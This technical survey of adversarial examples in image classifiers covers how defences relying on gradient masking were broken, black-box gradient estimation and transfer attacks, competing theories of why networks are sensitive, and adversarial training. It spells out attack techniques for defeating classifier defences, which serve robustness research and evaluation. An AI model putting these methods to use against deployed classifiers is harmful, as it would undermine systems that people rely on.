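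*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree. Because most tests give only a yes or no, it proposes several measures of that degree that require little computation.

### Seven of nine defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and their attacks overcame six of these completely and one partly. The networks are old, but researchers still use both of the main attack techniques.

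The first technique replaces a step that blocks the gradient with a smooth substitute. If a defence cleans the image x with a function q and passes the result to a classifier f, the output is f(q(x)). The program runs q as usual on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it treats q as if it returned its input unchanged, so it uses the gradient of f at q(x). This works because a cleaning step has to leave the image roughly as it was. When q changes the image's format, the program needs a different substitute, such as a ramp in place of a jump. The gradient is only approximately right, so the search usually needs more steps. Using the substitute on the forward pass as well worked much worse or not at all, because the search was attacking a different classifier.

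One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers' own results already contained a warning sign, because a network that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under their white-box search but only 67% on images computed for another network.

The second technique handles randomness by running the classifier several times on the same image and averaging the gradients before each step. This works because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average output. Suppose the random part of a single gradient is ten times as long as the average gradient and at right angles to it. The gradient from one run then has a cosine of only 0.10 with the direction the search needs, while the average over 100 runs has a cosine of about 0.71.

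Another of the defences resized each image at random to between 299 and 330 pixels and then padded it to 331, which allows about 12,500 patterns. Its developers considered an attack on many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled patterns at each step of their attack instead of using all of them. They reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an image as misclassified only if the network was wrong in all ten runs.

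| Defence | Images | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar steps | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

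The encoding in the second row still failed, despite the 30%, because adversarial training alone did better. The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces the image with the closest one that a generator can produce. The attack worked 45% of the time. The two defences that did not depend on masking were both forms of adversarial training.

### From 62% to 11%

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence proposed by Fort and Lakshminarayanan in 2024, gives the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and collects predictions from several of its layers. For each class, it ranks the layers' adjusted scores and uses the third highest. The defence looked convincing because it had withstood AutoAttack, and because unlimited perturbations towards a class such as "cat" produced cat-like shapes, as they had in networks that really were robust.

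In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its developers' code and tested it on 100 images from each of two datasets, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The original attack found only 60% of the errors in the positive control. A plot of the loss around an image had many spikes, most of which disappeared when the researchers held the randomness fixed.

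The main improvement was to compute the perturbations on a copy of the network that averages the layers' scores instead of ranking them, then apply those perturbations to the original network. Ranking had masked the gradient, probably because a small change to the image can switch which layer's score counts. The table shows how accuracy fell with each added change to the attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
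|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on the copy with averaged scores | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

With only 100 images, the true value behind a measured 11% could easily be 6% or 19%, but a drop of 50 points is far too large to be sampling error. The cat-like shapes were therefore not evidence of robustness. AutoAttack's result was also misleading, although AutoAttack does not always fail against randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* found it very effective against networks that choose at random among several models.

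Attacks can also contain errors. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues ran the attack in stages and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's output, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. Fort found the mistake, and the figures above come from the corrected version, for which Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images and checked them with a separate program.

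### Does reinforcement learning make a classifier robust?

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained classifiers by trial and reward. The network outputs a label, chosen at random half of the time, and its weights change only if the label is correct. On CIFAR-10, a small network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under 250 steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 7, compared with 5.00% for a network of the same design with ordinary training. Other tests gave very different results.

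| Test on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 budget of 7 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 11.96% |
| Perturbations computed on the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% |

Three of the warning signs are present. Perturbations from another network and a search without gradients both work far better than the network's own gradient. Raising the L2 budget from 0.5 to 2 also lowers accuracy only slightly, from 71.17% to 69.05%.

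The L∞ and L2 PGD results contradict each other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a perturbation within an L∞ budget of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 8/255 × √3,072, or 1.74. The perturbations that reduced accuracy to 15.76% are therefore all allowed under an L2 budget of 2, and true robust accuracy at that budget can't be much above 16%, but the L2 search gave 69.05%. At an L∞ budget of 16/255, the L2 norm is at most 3.48 and accuracy falls to 4.18%, while the L2 search with a budget of 3.5 gave 65.52%.

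The reinforcement-learning result is therefore gradient masking rather than robustness. Zou and colleagues more or less concede this, writing that such training makes damaging perturbations harder to find but does not remove them. They still consider the disruption useful in practice because many evaluations rely on standard PGD. But an attacker who can train an ordinary network on the same data doesn't need the masked gradient.

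Their explanation of the disruption is partly plausible. During the attack, successive gradients had a cosine of about 0.8 for the ordinary network and about −0.2 for the other network, so the steps against the other network partly cancelled out. They also cite that network's smaller gradients, but L2 PGD normalises the gradient, so a small one doesn't shorten the step. The L2 search was also weak against the ordinary network, leaving it with 14.26% accuracy at a budget of 3.5, where the L∞ results imply a worst-case accuracy of at most 0.29%.

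Their combination of reinforcement learning with training on perturbed images kept 32.41% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 19.55% for ordinary training on perturbed images. Square Attack uses no gradients, so gradient masking alone is unlikely to explain the advantage. However, reinforcement learning took 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100, so the network may have benefited from seeing many more perturbed images.

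### Estimating a gradient from the output

Someone who can see a classifier's scores but not its weights can estimate the input gradient by probing. The probes are random directions u_1 to u_n, whose entries follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The experimenter adds a small multiple σ of each direction to the image, subtracts the same multiple in a second run, and compares the two scores:

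ĝ = (1/n) · Σ_i [f(x + σu_i) − f(x − σu_i)] / (2σ) · u_i

The fraction estimates how fast the score f changes along u_i. Directions that raise the score get a positive weight in the average and those that lower it get a negative one, so the components along the true gradient g add up and the other components tend to cancel.

How well this works depends on n and d. For a nearly linear score, the part of ĝ along g has a length of about ‖g‖₂, and the random remainder has a length of about ‖g‖₂ · √(d/n). The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

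1/√(1 + d/n) = √(n/(n + d))

For a colour image with d = 150,528 and n = 1,000 directions, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is √(1,000/151,528), or 0.08. A single random direction typically has a cosine of 0.003 with the true gradient. After 2,000 runs of the classifier, a step along the estimate moves the score about 31 times as far as random noise of the same length, but only 8% as far as an equal step along the true gradient.

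In the linear example with 150,528 weights, a step along the exact gradient's sign flipped the label at 1.06 grey levels. A step along the sign of this estimate would have to be about 13 grey levels, which people would often notice. Raising the estimate's cosine with the true gradient to 0.5 takes about 50,000 directions, or 100,000 runs, and reduces the required step to 2.1 grey levels.

Estimating the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would take more than 150,000 runs. An experimenter who stops after 1,000 pixel values knows which way to move only those. Under an L∞ budget, moving them produces less than 1% of the full effect, compared with 8% for the random directions, which use every pixel value. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) cites earlier work in which random probing needed 100 to 1,000 times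 fewer runs than pixel-by-pixel estimation.

If the probe size σ is too large, the score may curve between the two runs, and if it is too small, rounding in the reported scores hides the difference. With σ = 0.001, a probe typically changes the linear classifier's score by only 0.004, which a service that reports two decimal places would not show. The same method can also work when a classifier has a rounding step inside it, as long as the probes are large enough to cross some of the rounding thresholds.

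### Using another model's gradient

In a transfer attack, the perturbations come from the exact gradient of a substitute model, trained on similar data or on the target's own answers. The attack can work even if that gradient is only slightly similar to the target's. With a cosine similarity of 0.1 and d = 150,528, an L2 step along the substitute's gradient still moves a nearly linear target score 39 times as far as typical random noise does. But a poor substitute can make the target look robust. In experiments by Zou and colleagues, every tested network of the same design kept more than 48% accuracy under perturbations computed on the reinforcement-learning network. These included the ordinary network, whose accuracy dropped to 5.81% under perturbations computed on itself. The problem was the source network, so a failed transfer test should be repeated with a substitute whose own gradients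 are known to work.

### Searching without a gradient

Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, shifts the colours in a square region of the image within the L∞ budget and keeps the change only if the loss rises. It therefore discards changes that lower the loss, which in plain random noise would cancel out those that raise it.

A search needs fewer runs of the classifier if it changes whole regions at once. Suppose it divides a colour image into 1,000 blocks of about 150 pixel values, shifts all the values in a block together, and finds the better direction for each block. If the gradient's entries are unrelated and follow a bell curve, the resulting change has √(1,000/150,528), or about 8%, of the effect of the full sign step, the same as with a gradient estimated from 1,000 random directions. The search does better if neighbouring entries tend to have the same sign.

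If the classifier returns only a label, an attacker can't tell whether a small change has helped. Boundary Attack, which Zarzecki and Arabas also describe, therefore starts from an image with so much noise that the label is already wrong. It then takes random steps along the decision boundary to find an image closer to the original that still gets a wrong label.

A failed gradient-free search is also weak evidence of robustness. Zarzecki and Arabas tried several general-purpose search methods, mostly modelled on evolution, on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Each run could test up to 250,000 perturbations. With an L∞ budget of 0.1 or 0.2, most methods changed the network's label for most images, but at 0.01, or 2.6 grey levels, practically all attempts failed. With a slightly larger budget of 0.015, Athalye and colleagues used a gradient search to reduce a CIFAR-10 network with thermometer encoding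 but no adversarial training to 1% accuracy.

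## Why classifiers are sensitive in these directions

If a classifier's score is nearly linear around an image, a gradient step changes the score about √d times as much as random noise of the same L2 length. This is also true of robust classifiers, so the √d factor can't explain why a faint change is enough to reach the decision boundary. The distance to a nearly flat boundary is the margin divided by the length of the gradient, f(x)/‖g‖₂. Researchers still disagree about why this ratio is so small in networks that classify ordinary photographs well.

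### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this sensitivity to linearity in 2014. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output 0 otherwise, so the whole network may behave much like a linear classifier near any given image. The effects of thousands of tiny pixel changes can then add up to a large change in the output. If this is right, a single gradient step should usually be enough to change the classifier's output, and the logits should change linearly with the size of the step. Goodfellow and colleagues observed both, although they showed the linear change in logits for only one image.

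Linearity explains how small changes to many pixel values add up, but the number of pixel values doesn't by itself explain why their sum exceeds the margin. Suppose we enlarge an image by replacing each pixel value with four copies, and a linear classifier without a constant term gives each copy the original weight. A sign step of size ε now lowers the score four times as much, but the margin is also four times as large, so the label flips at the same ε as before.

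In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so any straight line through image space can be divided into pieces on which the network is linear. Their program finds these pieces by following the line through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit's input rises from −1 at one end of the line to 3 at the other, the unit switches on a quarter of the way along.

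Researchers drew one line from each test image to an FGSM copy that the network misclassified, and another to a copy with random changes of the same size. The FGSM line crossed many linear pieces, and usually more than the random line did. If the linearity assumption held exactly, the image and its FGSM copy would lie on the same piece. For ordinarily trained networks on one of the two image collections, the median ratio of pieces crossed by the FGSM line to pieces crossed by the random line was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The difference is moderate, and for about a quarter of the images the FGSM line crossed no more pieces than the random one.

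The gradient could stay nearly the same even if the FGSM line crosses many of the network's linear pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along that line and found an average difference of more than 250%. They conclude that their results falsify the assumption behind the linear explanation.

The results refute the exact form of the linear explanation but don't rule out a weaker one. The change in the score depends only on the part of the gradient that lies along the perturbation. Suppose that, halfway along the path from the original image to the perturbed one, the gradient has gained a component 2.5 times as long as the original gradient and at right angles to the perturbation. The gradient has changed by 250%, yet the score still falls exactly as fast as the linear approximation predicts. Comparing the actual drop in the margin with the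 predicted drop would be more informative than measuring how much the gradient changes.

Comparing PGD, an iterative attack, with a single gradient step partly tests the linear explanation. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that this explanation has trouble accounting for why iterative attacks beat single steps. Curvature clearly matters, but in Mądry's tests on CIFAR-10, one step reduced accuracy about three quarters as much as 20 steps did.

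Evidence also weighs against the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are *too* linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear pieces around test images in networks trained to resist perturbations. If linearity were the problem, these more linear networks should have been easier to fool. They could still be more robust if their scores also have gentler slopes, because it would then take a larger change to the image to eliminate the margin.

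### Networks with random weights

Classifiers can have this sensitivity before any training. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved this in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) for ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers and a single output whose sign is the label.

The size of the perturbation follows from a short argument. Without constant terms, doubling the image doubles the output of a ReLU network, and the output equals g·x, where g is the input gradient at x. With random weights, g points in a random direction, so the cosine of its angle to x is typically about 1/√d. The output is therefore about ‖g‖₂ · ‖x‖₂/√d. Dividing by ‖g‖₂ gives the distance to the boundary:

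distance ≈ ‖x‖₂/√d

The hard part of the proof is showing that the gradient barely changes over this distance, so that one step is enough.

The expression ‖x‖₂/√d is the root-mean-square pixel value, which is about 0.5 for a typical photograph on the scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread over 150,528 pixel values, changes each by about 0.33 grey levels. For trained ImageNet networks, Paniagua and colleagues found perturbations with average L2 norms between 0.33 and 0.70. These are similar to 0.5, though the match could be a coincidence.

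The theorem applies to networks far wider than anyone could build. For a network with one hidden layer and 150,528 pixel values as input, the proof's width condition would require more than 10²⁵⁰ units in that layer, even with its unspecified constant set to 1. Depth also matters, because Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random network can be so deep that its output is almost constant and it has no adversarial examples.

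Image classifiers are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that adversarial examples exist for many such networks with random weights, but gives no way to find them. The distance within which an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist shrinks as the number of channels at each position grows, not as the total number of pixel values grows, so the result is of little use for a colour image with three channels.

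Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, obtained the shorter distance ‖x‖₂/√d, up to a constant factor, and proved that a single gradient step finds the perturbation with at least 95% probability. Their argument combines three facts about a random network, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output at the image is at most a.
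- The gradient there has a length of at least C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C.

The gradient then has length at least 2C/3 everywhere within that distance. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. A slightly longer argument shows that a single straight step also works. The proof requires a fixed depth, limits on how fast the number of channels grows from layer to layer, and smooth activation functions. Daniely and Mehalel only conjecture that the result extends to ReLU.

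An untrained network recognises nothing, so a flipped sign isn't a meaningful error. The theorems show that sensitivity need not come from the training data, because it is present before training. Training can change both the margin and the gradient, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether the sensitivity survives. One could track √d · |f(x)|/(‖g‖₂ · ‖x‖₂) during training. It is about 1 for a random network, and if it stayed there while accuracy rose, training would have left the original sensitivity in place.

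### More pixel values, smaller changes

Other theorems claim that adversarial examples are unavoidable for *any* classifier in many dimensions. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in a high-dimensional cube almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half of the volume. A 2018 theorem by Shafahi and colleagues applies this to a class that takes up less than half of the cube of possible images. The share of its images that are either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of another label is at least

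1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube. If the images were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and a perturbation of length 1 would be enough for 99.3% of them, however many pixel values they had.

Real photographs are far from evenly spread. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) estimated the volume of the smallest box containing all the images of a class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 × 96 pixels, the average volume was about exp(−2.91 × 27,648) of the cube's. U must then be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing for perturbations shorter than about 160, while the greatest possible distance between two images of that size is 166. The volume estimate is rough, since most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred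 originals, but it would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then measured how the perturbation needed to fool a network changes with image size. They reduced high-resolution pictures to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 pixels and trained separate networks for each size on three tasks: identifying seeds, identifying dishes of food, and telling which of ten AI generators had produced a picture. They used four architectures, each trained normally and with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks. For each image, they used small gradient steps to find the shortest perturbation they could that fooled the network. They then recorded the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of images.

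The table converts their figures for the most robust network at each size into grey levels and L2 norms.

| Task | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 norm, 64 × 64 | L2 norm, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 grey levels | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 grey levels | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI generators | 2.1 grey levels | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The changes become fainter as the images grow, but their total length increases. A classifier that first averaged each large image down to 64 × 64 would need the same mean squared change at both sizes. If the total length needed stayed the same, as concentration of measure suggests, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39, because the larger image has 39 times as many pixel values. The measured factors were between these two cases, at about 15 for seeds, 6 for food and 22 for AI generators.

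Some ordinary networks were affected more strongly. For a ResNet-50 that identified AI generators, even the total length fell, from 0.29 to 0.16. That task probably depends on fine traces left by the generators, and shrinking the picture blurs them. A larger picture contains both more numbers and more fine detail, so this experiment varies both at once. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from geometry, the images or the networks.

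The theorem also extends to targeted attacks. Targeting a class that fills only a thousandth of the cube adds at most about 1.5 to the distance, which matters less as images grow. The proof again assumes that U stays bounded. In the experiments at 400 × 400, targeted perturbations were on average 1.5 to 2 times as long as untargeted ones. This gap narrowed as images grew for seeds and food, but not for AI generators.

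### Patterns that predict the class but are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that classifiers are sensitive in these directions because photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the class. On this view, a network trained only for accuracy learns to use these patterns, and because they are faint, a small perturbation can replace the patterns of one class with those of another.

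They tested this by training a network on deliberately wrong labels. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe the experiment in a simplified version with two classes, cats and guacamole:

1. Train a network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Use it to perturb every cat until the network answers "guacamole", and every guacamole until it answers "cat".
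3. Train a new network on the perturbed photographs only, with the labels that the first network now gives them. Every picture that looks like a cat has the label "guacamole", and the reverse.
4. Test the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network classified ordinary photographs with good accuracy, although no picture labelled "cat" in its training data had looked like a cat. It would have got nearly every test photograph wrong if it had learned from what people can see, and half of them right if it had learned nothing. It must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also applies to unperturbed photographs.

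Shamir and colleagues accept the result but offer a geometric explanation. In their picture, the photographs lie on a flat surface, with the first network's boundary a distance e below the cats and e above the guacamole. The perturbation pushes each cat down by 2e, and the new network learns to label the pushed-down cats "guacamole". If the new boundary settles a distance e above them, it is in the same place as the first network's boundary, so an ordinary cat lies above it and gets the label "cat".

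This works only if the new boundary happens to settle at about the right height. If it settled more than 2e above the pushed-down cats, the classifier would label ordinary cats "guacamole". Shamir and colleagues object in turn that nobody has explained what makes one pattern robust and another fragile. They add that the two explanations don't necessarily contradict each other.

### Boundaries that tilt or cling to the photographs

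Shamir's explanation is one of several in which the shape of the decision boundary causes the sensitivity. In an earlier version from 2016, Tanay and Griffin proposed that the boundary tilts until it lies close to the images along directions in which the data hardly vary.

A classifier can be sensitive to a pixel that contains no information about the class. Suppose images have two pixels, and every image of one class is (1, 0) and every image of the other is (−1, 0). The score x₁ separates the classes, with a boundary at a distance of 1 from each image. The score x₁ + 10x₂ gives the images the same labels, but its boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.10, away. The shortest perturbation that reaches this boundary changes the first pixel by about 0.01 and the second, which is 0 in both classes, by about 0.10.

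Training may not correct the tilt. In a linear classifier, the update to a weight is proportional to the pixel value it multiplies, and here the second value is always zero. The weight of 10 would keep its random starting value unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, reduced it. This is one way an untrained classifier's sensitivity could survive training.

Shamir and colleagues extend the idea to curved boundaries. Natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. Typical compression networks reduce the number of dimensions by a factor of 10 to 100. In their model, training first pulls the boundary close to this surface, then bends it into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. This is easier when the classifier's output changes steeply at right angles to the surface, because a shallow dimple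 is then enough for a confident answer. The steepness also makes it easy to cross the boundary by leaving the surface.

Under this model, a perturbation towards "guacamole" looks like noise rather than anything green because it moves the image almost at right angles to the direction of real guacamole photographs. The model can be tested, because it predicts that the boundary approaches the surface early in training and that perturbations confined to the surface must be longer. In toy examples with a line in two dimensions and a plane in three, Shamir and colleagues watched a small network's boundary first move close to the data and then bend.

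A gradient at nearly right angles to the surface is weak evidence for the model. If the surface has 1% to 10% as many dimensions as the full space, even a random direction typically makes an angle of 72 to 84 degrees with it, so the measured angle has to be compared with that baseline. Salvatore and colleagues cite work from 2019 that found adversarial examples on the surface too, so leaving the surface can't be the whole explanation. According to Shamir and colleagues, the same work treats the examples on the surface as ordinary errors of generalisation.

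### The set of images a network is sure about

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%, whether or not the images resemble anything. They argue that if the set for "cat" extends through nearly all of image space, every photograph of a dog must lie close to it.

Each sample from the set starts as an image of uniform random noise, which is changed along the gradient that raises the class's probability until that probability passes 90%. Two statistics then estimate the dimension of the samples. The first is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the samples' principal directions. It equals k if the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others. The second compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest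 neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension rises. With a limited number of samples, the second estimate gives only a lower bound for high-dimensional sets.

| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, network's set | Participation ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
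| CLIP, 224 × 224 images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

The neighbour method gave at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, so Salvatore and colleagues used a high similarity score instead of the 90% probability. The samples looked like noise, and a string of random letters gave as high a dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

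A simple model in support of this argument treats the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. Each missing dimension adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional set to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. But a squared distance of 50 is a distance of 7.1, while a CIFAR-10 perturbation within the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74. The model therefore reproduces the fall in distance as dimension increases, but not distances as short as those of adversarial perturbations.

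### Eighteen networks

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie further from a given image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, from an ordinary one with no robust accuracy to some of the most robust available. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250, and the squared distance from a random noise image to the set rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter. A smaller group of ImageNet networks showed similar trends.

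In a few cases, the samples began to look like the class. For one of the most robust networks, people could recognise horses, dogs and deer, whose sets had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the samples were unrecognisable and the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. Even the most robust networks had ratios far above the figure of about 10 for photographs, and the main directions in which their samples varied matched those of photographs hardly better than chance.

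If a classifier's output is continuous, an image it scores above 90% stays above 90% after a small enough change in any direction. Strictly speaking, the set of images scoring above 90% therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, even for robust networks. The participation ratio instead measures how the samples are spread out, which depends on how Salvatore and colleagues produced them.

The random starting images strongly affect the participation ratio. Uniform noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, with a total variance of 3,072/12 = 256. If the search adds changes with a total variance of 1, spread over ten directions and unrelated to the noise, the participation ratio of the results is still 3,058. If the changes have a total variance of 100, it drops to 122. A ratio of 3,060 may therefore mean only that the search stopped very close to where it started. Since a short search produces both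 a high ratio and a small distance, the two predictions are not independent tests.

The same calculation weakens an objection to Ilyas from Salvatore and colleagues. They argue that if networks merely relied on fragile patterns, robust networks would ignore those patterns and would not compress the entire set. But a network that ignores faint patterns needs larger changes to reach 90% confidence, and larger changes lower the participation ratio.

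The comparison with people is also uneven, because people would still confidently recognise a cat in a mildly noisy photograph or a pencil drawing, but the estimate for natural images includes only photographs from the datasets. The 90% threshold is also stricter for robust networks. Ordinary networks often assign at least 95% confidence to test photographs, while robust ones assign only 60% to 70% to photographs they classify correctly, so the search has to raise a robust network's confidence well above its usual level.

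Most importantly, the evidence is a correlation. Nobody trained these 18 networks to have low-dimensional sets, and most of the robust ones came from related training methods, which could have produced both the robustness and the lower dimension. In places, Salvatore and colleagues conclude more cautiously that reducing the dimension may be necessary for robustness. The data are consistent with this but don't establish it.

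### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Several of these explanations are compatible. Near-linearity describes how a perturbation's effect accumulates, while the others are proposed reasons why the slope is steep compared with the margin. The tilted boundary is a simple linear case of the dimpled one, and weights left over from random initialization could cause the tilt. The large confident sets that Salvatore and colleagues found could follow from any of these explanations.

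The remaining disagreements are about what the sensitive directions contain, whether the number of inputs matters in itself, and whether the size of the confident set is a cause or a symptom of the sensitivity. The following experiments would help settle them.

| Experiment | One possible result | The opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the wrong-label experiment after removing from each perturbation the directions in which photographs vary most | The new network fails on ordinary photographs, which favours fragile but predictive patterns | It still succeeds, which favours the dimpled boundary |
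| Enlarge 64 × 64 photographs to 400 × 400 by copying pixels, then train new networks on them | The mean squared change needed stays the same, so fine detail caused the earlier drop | It falls, so the number of inputs or the architecture matters |
| Train a network to be unsure about noise-like images, without showing it any perturbed photographs | Robust accuracy on photographs rises, so the size of the confident set is a cause | It stays near zero, so the size is a symptom |

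The wrong-label test is the hardest to do well, because photographs vary at least slightly in almost every direction and the result could depend on the cut-off the experimenter chooses. Repeating the test with several cut-offs, and with random directions removed as a control, would show how much that choice matters. Shafahi and colleagues copied the pixels of MNIST digits in this way, which is a partial precedent for the enlarged photographs, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the digits too simple for a conclusive result.

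## Training on gradient noise and on random noise

If gradient directions reveal errors that random noise misses, training on gradient perturbations should also remove more of those errors than training on random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this in 2014 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using maxout networks on MNIST and FGSM with ε = 0.25. In one version, half of the training loss came from clean digits and half from FGSM copies, which the program recomputed as the weights changed:

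½ · J(θ, x, y) + ½ · J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), y)

In two control runs, they trained on random noise instead. They then attacked each network with FGSM.

| Training images | Errors on FGSM images | Average confidence in the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits only | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random noise, ±ε at each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Random noise, uniform between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
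| Clean digits and FGSM copies | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training on random noise made almost no difference. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the FGSM-trained network had 1,600 units per layer rather than the original 240, and Goodfellow and colleagues don't give the size of the noise-trained networks. Mądry and colleagues later found that larger networks withstand one-step perturbations better even when trained only on clean images. Size may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not the whole drop in error from about 90% to 18%.

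Similarly, Sutton and colleagues found that training CIFAR-10 networks on even large random noise did not make them much less susceptible to gradient perturbations, and it greatly reduced their accuracy on clean images.

### Why training on random noise changes so little

Random noise is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so it barely changes the loss that training is meant to reduce. Suppose a two-class linear classifier for 28 × 28 images has normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.05, and it labels an image correctly with a margin of 5. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), or 0.0067.

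Random-sign noise of ±0.25 typically moves the margin by 0.35 in either direction and raises the average loss to only 0.0071. An FGSM step of the same size lowers the margin by 7.8, to −2.8, and raises the loss to 2.88. The size of the weight update depends on how steeply the loss changes with the margin. On average, noise barely changes this slope, so training on the noisy image is almost the same as training on the clean one. After the FGSM step, the slope is about 140 times as large as on the clean image.

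For a linear classifier, training on FGSM images amounts to replacing the margin in the loss with the margin minus ε‖w‖₁. This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a penalty proportional to ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But the weight-decay penalty remains however large the margin is, whereas the effect of FGSM training fades once the margin is well above ε‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues found that L1 weight decay on the first layer of a maxout network stopped it from learning properly even with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε that worked for FGSM training.

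### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues turned adversarial training into a general optimisation problem:

min_θ average over (x, y) of [ max_{‖r‖∞ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + r, y) ]

The inner maximum represents the attack and is the highest loss that any perturbation r within the budget can cause for one image. The outer minimum represents training, which searches for weights θ that make this worst-case loss small on average. A network with a very small worst-case loss on every image would resist all perturbations within the budget, however an attacker found them.

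For each batch of images, the program does the following:

1. Hold the weights fixed and search for a damaging perturbation of each image with PGD, starting from a random point.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, treating the perturbations as constants.
3. Update the weights and move on to the next batch.

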